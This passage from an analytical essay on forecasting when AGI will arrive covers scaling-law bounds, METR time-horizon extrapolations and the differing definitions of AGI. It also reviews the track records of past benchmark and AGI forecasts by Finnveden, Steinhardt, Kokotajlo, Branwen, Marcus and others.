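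The calculation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, the law's lower limit, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the unpredictability of human text itself. L − E is then the average amount of evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether a text is human. An ideal judge knows the exact probability of every token, both under the model and in real text.

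A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of 9 to 1. Evidence adds up when we measure it in logarithms, so the judge needs a total of ln 9, or about 2.2. Real people notice much less than an ideal judge, so the method multiplies the length by a slowdown factor s. The number of tokens a judge has to read is roughly

k = s × ln 9 / (L − E)

The fitted constants give an excess of about 0.25 for Chinchilla, the 2022 model the law is named after. An ideal judge would need about 9 tokens to identify Chinchilla's writing, and a person 50 times slower would need about 440.

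Larger models can pass for human over longer texts, but doubling the length takes about 90 times the compute. This is because doubling the length requires halving the excess loss, which falls as C^(−0.154) when developers divide compute, C, optimally between model size and training text.

This makes the forecast extremely sensitive to the length chosen. Epoch AI's staff estimated the length that transformative AI would need, with a 15th percentile of about 3,100 tokens, roughly a long blog post, and an 85th percentile of about 142,000, roughly a book. The second length is about 45 times the first, but under the scaling law it requires about 60 billion times as much compute. Their range for the slowdown factor, about 10 to 290, widens the compute range by another factor of several billion. Experiments that time how quickly people recognise a model's text could narrow the slowdown range, but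 choosing the length would still depend largely on judgement.

The result is an upper bound on the compute required, because a system can be competent without passing for human. For example, a Go program can play brilliantly in a style that experts immediately recognise as a machine's. Barnett and Besiroglu call the bound soft, since the scaling law may not hold so far beyond the data, and describe their estimate as highly speculative. Their first distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. They adjusted it because transformative AI hadn't appeared, but admitted that they had no principled way to do so.

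Critics objected that the irreducible loss, E, doesn't mark human level. It is the loss that one kind of model would approach on one collection of text, and another architecture could have a different limit. People are also much worse than GPT models at predicting tokens, so their loss is far above this limit. Barnett replied that the method doesn't depend on how well people predict text, only on whether they can recognise a model's writing. This answers the point about human prediction, but the method still requires E to equal the true unpredictability of text. Barnett accepted that it probably doesn't, partly because a model can use only a limited amount of earlier text.

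A small error in E could remove the upper bound altogether. If the true unpredictability is 0.01 lower than E, the writing of every model of this kind contains at least 0.01 of evidence per token that it is not human, however much compute the developer used. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal one would then recognise the model's writing after about 11,000 tokens, so the model could not pass for human over the length of a book.

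Critics also pointed out that an important new paper differs from everything written before it, so a model could imitate typical papers perfectly without being able to make discoveries. Barnett agreed this was a good point but thought language models could already produce new work, such as poems, that went beyond their training text.

### From a time horizon to a date

Time horizons are easier to interpret than loss, because most people have some idea of what a month's work involves. Going from a horizon of 16 hours, about the most METR could reliably measure in May 2026, to a horizon of H hours takes log₂(H/16) doublings. The table shows how long those doublings take at METR's fastest doubling time, at its later estimate for models since 2023, and at the seven months in its original paper.

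| Horizon that counts as AGI | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days | At 129 days | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 36 months | 60 months |

The dates, counted from May 2026, run from March 2027 to May 2031. Every date assumes that the exponential trend continues, so the spread comes entirely from the choice of doubling time and threshold. With a doubling time of 129 days, raising the threshold from one work-month to three work-years moves the date back by almost two years.

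Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered this kind of threshold in 2026. He forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. He cut the horizon he thinks such an AI needs from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, so on a straight trend line it brings his date forward by 5 to 11 months, even if AI is improving no faster than he had thought.

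Several arguments favor a short threshold. Alexander argues that most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. If the average employee of an AI company leaves within a year, a succession of workers with horizons under a year can evidently do valuable work. He reports that the AI Futures team thought a horizon of a few weeks to a few months would be enough for AI to start seriously improving itself.

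But somebody has to split the project, pass on what earlier workers learned and notice when the plan is wrong, and these may be the hardest parts of the work. A model with a one-month horizon on METR's tidy tasks might also handle only much shorter tasks in an ordinary job, and Alexander accepts that the horizon needed in practice could be a very different number on METR's chart.

Any finite horizon chosen as the threshold for general intelligence is a judgement about how much independent work is enough. An AI that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

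### How often the AI has to succeed

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. Most employers would agree, at least for work that is costly to check.

METR's ratio of 50% horizons to 80% horizons is about five to one, so a 16-hour horizon at 50% success becomes a little over three hours at 80%. Requiring 80% success adds log₂5, or about 2.3, doublings to every row of the table. These extra doublings take about 7 months at the fastest doubling time and 16 months at the slowest.

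Models reach higher success rates only on shorter tasks. If METR's formula for success rates holds with the same ratio, the 16-hour model succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than five minutes. The 99% figure is very rough, since models occasionally fail even very easy tasks.

Results from real work suggest that an 80% horizon of one work-month will take longer to reach. Naam's estimate for OpenAI's agents is 16 minutes, which is 9.3 doublings short of a work-month, compared with 5.7 on METR's tasks. The doubling times in the table may also be too short for real work, where Naam found slower growth.

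Marcus's objection delays the predicted date, but it doesn't change the growth rate if the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, because both then double equally fast. People also fail at long tasks, and METR leaves out their failures when it calculates how long a task takes. Repeated attempts can also make up for some unreliability. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. This helps only if someone can easily recognise the successful attempt, and it helps much less if every attempt fails for the same reason.

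### Different definitions, different dates

People who give different dates for AGI are often forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects several examples. The clearest comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by ability alone. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as also requiring businesses to adopt the machines. They also report that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

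In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus put the arrival of AGI at about 2033. Metaculus has to define AGI by criteria that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this sets a lower bar and probably makes its dates earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, used a much more demanding definition in 2026. Under it, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

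| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2026 | A system meets the website's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

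The condition in the third row makes the date look earlier. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and whose conditional median is 2050, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and they set that level at 100%. This definition gives premise 5 the known point it needs on the scale. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but two scores are a very weak basis for a trend. The scores are also averages that hide severe weaknesses, particularly in long-term memory, which may not improve at the same rate as the rest.

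Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may still be predicting different stages of its development and use. An AI can have an ability in the laboratory long before businesses use it widely, and it may take longer still to change the economy. American manufacturing became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

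Kokotajlo's forecast and the median of 2050 also concern different milestones. An automated coder has to master one profession, while the institute's definition of AGI covers law, medicine, management and every other mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could therefore expect an automated coder before 2030 and still give 2050 for AGI.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated coders to speed up AI research so much that most other abilities soon follow. Anyone who puts automated coders and those other abilities 20 years apart must expect a much smaller speedup, perhaps because experiments need scarce computers or because other professions are harder to learn from data. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters more generally predict very different dates even when they share a definition and have the same information.

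## How dated extrapolations have turned out

When forecasters share a definition and the same information but still disagree, their past record is one of the few ways left to choose between them. The best evidence comes from people who wrote down in advance what they would measure, when, and what they expected. Many people have done this for test scores, but there is much less to check for AGI itself.

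*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains part of the difference. The scaling hypothesis holds that models become more capable as their training compute grows. In its weak version, a model's errors fall as a power law in compute, which an experiment could refute. The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the errors fall. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment could refute the strong version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

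### Finnveden's curves

Late in 2020, the researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's results to larger models that nobody had built yet. Brown and colleagues had tested eight models of different sizes on the same benchmarks. The small models did unusually well for their size because all eight had trained on 300 billion tokens, more than the small ones needed. Plotting scores against size would therefore have been misleading, so Finnveden plotted them against loss. He then used the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss.

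He also put the scores on a common scale, where 0 is chance performance and 1 is his guess at the best possible result, usually about five points above human performance. On a four-choice test with a maximum of 95%, a score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5.

Performance improved smoothly and at similar rates in most of the 11 categories of task. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and the adversarial questions of ANLI, which barely improved until the largest models. One reader attributed the first two exceptions to tokenization, since a model that receives numbers in chunks of several digits has to learn what each chunk contains before it can add. The overall average that Brown and colleagues plotted also rose steeply at the end, largely because ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic. Much of this acceleration disappeared when Finnveden gave each category equal weight.

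He fitted both straight lines and S-curves, and preferred S-curves because scores have a maximum. He expected near-perfect scores to take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and more likely 100,000 to 1,000,000 times. That larger range would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He thought better hardware and software could cut the cost to $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years.

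Finnveden kept this forecast separate from any forecast of AGI. He thought a model with near-perfect scores could take over tasks such as customer service and routine research assistance, but would still be much worse than people at many important things. A language researcher who commented on the projections doubted that such scores were evidence of even that much ability. Google's T5 model, after fine-tuning, had already roughly matched people on the SuperGLUE tests, with no transformative effect. People also disagree about the answers to many test questions like these, so a model can match their average score without being reliable enough to replace them.

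Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) compared the curves with the results of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. He added two more models in 2023. The compute figures below are estimates, since Google and OpenAI didn't publish everything he needed.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Above the curve | Below the curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 times | SuperGLUE | Story and sentence completion, pronouns, factual questions | On trend |
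| PaLM-2 | 12 to 45 times | Much the same as PaLM | Much the same as PaLM | On trend |
| GPT-4 | About 64 times | School science questions | Pronouns, reading with arithmetic | On trend or slightly below |

The curves predicted performance well, but the GPT-4 check used only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and models were already near the maximum score on some of those four. Finnveden also put little weight on PaLM's average, because how much each benchmark counts towards it is arbitrary.

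PaLM's being on trend was also slightly disappointing, because the curves account only for compute and a later model with better algorithms should have beaten them. PaLM appeared two years after GPT-3. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as one estimate suggests, that progress would have been worth about nine times the compute, and PaLM should have been roughly twice as far along the logarithmic axis as its actual compute placed it. Finnveden concluded that the result looked more like a small miss.

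These models also tested only a small part of the forecast, which extended to a millionfold increase in compute. GPT-4's increase was about 64-fold.

The Chinchilla scaling law then gave forecasters good reason to revise their AGI forecasts without any new test results, in opposite directions depending on whether they used benchmark trends or the size of the human brain. The law showed how to get a lower loss from the same compute, so Finnveden's projected benchmark scores moved closer. Forecasts that start from a brain-sized network, as one part of Cotra's model does, moved further away because such a network needs much more text under the new law. When Finnveden put the law into his copy of that part of the model, the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold.

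Extrapolating the growth in model size would have produced a large overestimate. From June 2018 to May 2020, OpenAI's largest model grew about 1,500-fold. The same growth over the next 23 months would have led to a model with about 260 trillion parameters in April 2022. PaLM, which appeared that month, was nearly 500 times smaller. Finnveden's curves relate scores to compute rather than to calendar dates, so they avoid this error but also can't predict when anything will happen.

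### Back-tests on known results

Forecasters can test a method without waiting for new models. They hide the largest models' results, fit a curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, did this with 11 model designs in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute.

Owen used an S-curve to predict the overall scores of models with ten times the compute on two broad collections of tests. The predictions were accurate to within 6 percentage points on average. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so the method is accurate enough to be useful for forecasts a year or so ahead. The errors grew as Owen extrapolated further.

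Individual tasks were harder to predict. Owen's curves came within 10% on more than half of them but missed some by much more. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and falls on a few. An average is easier to predict because an error on one task has little effect on it and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

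Owen's method also needs models that have already made some progress. If every model scores close to zero, S-curves that rise at very different points fit the data about equally well. Anyone forecasting AGI faces this problem with every ability that today's models lack completely. Back-testing is also easier than real forecasting, because the analyst already knows the results when choosing which kind of curve to fit.

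### The contest on MATH

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. On one of them, a set of competition problems called MATH, the best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model reached 50%, a score they hadn't expected until 2025.

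The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They expected the best model to score 57%, but it scored 68%. They had given the MATH and MMLU results very little probability. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) called progress on MATH much faster than predicted. His own guess in 2021 had been even lower than the forecasters'.

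These forecasts were too cautious, but it isn't clear that extrapolation would have done better. A score of 7% is near the flat bottom of an S-curve, where Owen's method works badly. The model that reached 50% was Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, so scale only partly explains its score. The forecasters probably also underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. If so, they were less surprised by progress per dollar than by progress per year.

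In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with those of Hypermind, Metaculus and a tournament that included AI experts and people with strong general forecasting records. Steinhardt and Metaculus did best, and both were well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. But Steinhardt had just seen MATH scores jump, while the original Hypermind forecasts dated from 2021. His success is therefore better evidence for updating forecasts quickly than for any particular forecasting method.

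### One scale for many benchmarks

Single benchmarks soon reach their maximum, so a long-run forecast needs a way to connect them. Ho and colleagues did this by giving every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50%. The number α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and is larger when the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They didn't use release dates or compute figures in the fit, so the steady rise in capability they found over time wasn't something they had assumed.

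They also asked how well a straight line extrapolated from September 2024 would have predicted the following year, and found that it would have been slightly too low. They picked that month as the hardest case because the first reasoning models were about to appear. A change of method that many people considered a breakthrough therefore caused only a small error on this scale, at least within a year.

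The rate may have changed before then. The best fit has a break in April 2024, after which scores on the scale rise 1.95 times as fast. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time. The break agrees with METR's time horizons, which also seem to grow faster from about 2024, but the two measures are based on many of the same models.

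In 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that the best model would reach about 4.4 on their scale by October 2028, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units, which allows a rough early check. GPT-4 has 1.60 on the original scale and 125.8 on the index, and GPT-5 has 2.65 and 150. A line through these two pairs converts GPT-6 Astra's index score of 167, from September 2026, to about 3.39 on the original scale. The projected value for that month was about 3.26, so progress was almost three months ahead of the projection. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, so a lead this small could disappear.

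In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best score on the same index would reach 169 by the end of the year. It was then 154 and rising by about 15.5 points a year. Astra had nearly reached 169 by September. Cotra's time-horizon forecast from the same month was much less accurate. She had the same information for both forecasts, so the difference came from the trend she extrapolated.

Progress on a single test can be much more abrupt. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI had meanwhile found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, corrected the test and reduced it to 43 problems. The two scores therefore aren't strictly comparable, but corrections alone can't explain a rise of that size.

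Under this formula, scores on one test can rise suddenly even when overall capability grows steadily. Going from 5% to 95% requires a capability increase of 5.9/α. At the average rate of 0.55 points a year, this takes more than ten years on a benchmark with α = 1, but only about two years if α = 5. A forecaster who sees only the first few scores can't tell which kind of benchmark it is. Ho and colleagues also warned that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because almost all the models tested on them score near zero.

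### Early forecasts of AGI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Neither forecast came true, and Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

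Sceptics often cite these failures against today's forecasts. The failures do count against the argument from impression, since both men had watched computers learn to prove theorems and play board games within a few years and expected the rest to follow. But neither had measurements over many years to extrapolate. Moravec had such measurements and his hardware forecast held up well, although it didn't establish when machines would think.

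The track record of AGI forecasts is also uninformative about when AGI will arrive. Until it arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong and the rest can't be scored, so the record would consist entirely of failures whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. The perfect record so far of people who have said "not yet" is uninformative for the same reason.

Forecasts of more specific milestones are easier to check. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI experts forecast when machines would reach various milestones, such as writing high-school history essays, which they expected by about 2023. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in Asterisk, found that only one result had fallen outside the experts' 90% intervals, which was that AI still couldn't beat people at the video game Angry Birds. This is less impressive if the intervals were wide, since a 30-year interval is hard to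 miss. Alexander was also much less impressed after he looked at a second survey, from 2022.

### Branwen's predictions

Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* says little about dates, so its forecasts are hard to score, but its general bet that scaling would keep working succeeded. It also accuses AI researchers of making forecasts without a coherent model of progress and of learning nothing when their predictions fail.

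Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) made more specific predictions for the next two years. An outside evaluator graded them in October 2024, but the verdicts below are Branwen's own, added later.

| Prediction in 2022 | Branwen's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong, and the most important mistake |
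| Somebody will get around to generating music | Right |
| Transformers will start to replace older methods for data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Not yet proven, and researchers moved on |
| Models will keep learning after training as a natural result of scale | Supported by research, but not used in practice |
| Gato, Google DeepMind's general-purpose agent, might gain striking new abilities in a larger version | Unknown, because the company stopped the work |
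| At least one major development will surprise everyone | Right, probably the launch of ChatGPT |

Branwen was better at predicting what researchers would be able to do than what companies would choose to do. ChatGPT's success caused Branwen's largest error and ended the Gato project, because Google reacted by moving its researchers to a competing chatbot. Nobody could have predicted this from a curve of loss against compute. Any forecast of when AGI will arrive or change the world depends on many such choices by companies.

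Branwen had also warned in the essay that most things that look possible will not happen within two years, often for trivial reasons such as a key engineer leaving, even though most will happen within 10 to 20. If that is right, specific products a few years ahead may be harder to forecast than general progress over a decade.

### Scenarios graded year by year

Daniel Kokotajlo described a possible future year by year in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), before most people had heard of language models. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions:

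| Year predicted | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 of 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 of 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 of 16 | 4 | 5 |

About 54% of the scenario's predictions were fully correct and 20% were wrong. This is impressive for a detailed story, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. But accuracy fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, and the later years matter most for AGI. One reader wondered how much of the success came from careful forecasting and how much from paying attention to language models when few others did.

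In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. They graded the scenario themselves and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of its pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would arrive after 37 months at 65% of the pace, or 32 months at 75%.

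On this reading, the scenario is late by months rather than decades, assuming the ratio stays the same. But the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, and the grading covers only the slower years before that. Actual progress will fall further behind the scenario if the speedup never comes, though the delay could stay short if the speedup comes later than predicted but is just as strong.

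It is too early to grade Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027, but his reasoning can already be checked. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from his essay. It rates three as on track, two as still open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade away. The grader runs a website that scores AGI predictions and invited others to check the grades.

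In an earlier audit, Nathan Delisle found Aschenbrenner's figures for compute and algorithms mostly accurate through June 2025. Those figures support premises 1 and 3 of the argument, but not premises 4 and 5.

### A median date that moved later

On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, reaching August 2028. During the same year, models were reaching the maximum score on one benchmark after another. The later date could have a more ordinary explanation than forecasters losing faith in benchmarks.

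One reason forecast dates move later is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each year. The median wait is about 6.6 years. If a year passes without the event and the forecaster keeps the 10% estimate, the median wait is still about 6.6 years, so the median date moves a year later. If the date moves later by less than the time that has passed, that can mean forecasters have become more optimistic.

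Metaculus's definition may also have mattered. It requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including convincing judges in conversation that it is human and learning an old video game. Developers have little reason to build or enter a system for these tests, so models can improve quickly while the criteria remain unmet for some time.

### How the sceptics have done

Forecasts of slow progress should also be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, but models reached 33%. LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding problems from new contests, so the forecast and the result may refer to different sets of problems. This could explain some of the gap, but the score was more than twice what the panel expected, so the panel probably underestimated progress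 too.

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data failed even faster. A new model passed the curve's implied ceiling within weeks of the preprint.

Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no massive advance, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Epoch AI's data list about 20 models from that year with at least as much training compute as one would expect of a GPT-4-level model, so progress was more widespread than he predicted, although compute is only a rough measure of ability. He was right about GPT-5, which didn't appear that year. Whether there was a massive advance depends on how one counts the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released that autumn.

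Marcus complained that one attempt to grade his predictions was neither serious nor balanced. A reader advised him to word them so that even an unfriendly grader would have to agree on the outcome. For instance, he could have said that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Someone would still have to judge the size of each improvement, but the prediction would be much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

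In January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who is sceptical of much AI hype, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2025) is the seventh review. Most of his predictions were for the first few years, so the reviews increasingly concern a small number of long-range ones.

Even people who expect fast progress have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months she thought the prediction had failed. When she checked it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of ten of her forecasts, she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed. Success is harder to judge for a milestone than for a score, even when the milestone is as concrete as a published paper.

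### Which forecasts people remember

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember striking successes and embarrassing failures. If 50 people each write a detailed scenario, and each scenario has a 5% chance of looking impressive a few years later through luck alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Kokotajlo's record is unlikely to be pure luck, since he made dozens of specific predictions. But nobody has compiled the scenarios from 2021 that turned out badly, so it is hard to know how much credit his method deserves.

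Tournaments reduce this problem by fixing a list of questions in advance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. Questions about the near future get answers first, so an early assessment mostly tests short-range forecasts rather than the long-range ones that the argument for AGI needs.

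Other forecasts cannot be checked because companies keep the relevant information secret. A researcher who used scaling laws to predict GPT-4's properties in February 2023 could check only some of the predictions when the model came out a month later. OpenAI published little about how it had trained the model, as *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* explains, so nobody could check the predictions about inputs, which would have tested the reasoning most directly.

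The choice of benchmarks also introduces a bias. A useful benchmark has to be hard enough that current models do badly and easy enough that they soon make some progress. Finnveden noted that researchers often kept only the questions that an existing model had got wrong. Scores on such a test are almost guaranteed to start low, and researchers build a harder test once scores get close to the maximum. A chart of many benchmarks therefore shows one steep climb after another, partly because people stop plotting tests on which scores don't improve.

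The filtering can also mislead in the other direction, because a test made only of questions that models fail can make them look worse at ordinary work than they are. Finnveden expected later benchmarks to become narrower and stranger as their makers searched for remaining weaknesses, so a model could transform the economy while still failing some of them.

Ho and colleagues' combined scale reduces the effect of any one test but still depends on which benchmarks were chosen. Their 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where answers are easy to mark, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. The successful forecasts are about progress on this kind of task. Nobody has built a comparable series of measurements for running a project over several years or deciding which problem is worth working on, so no extrapolation of those abilities has been tested.
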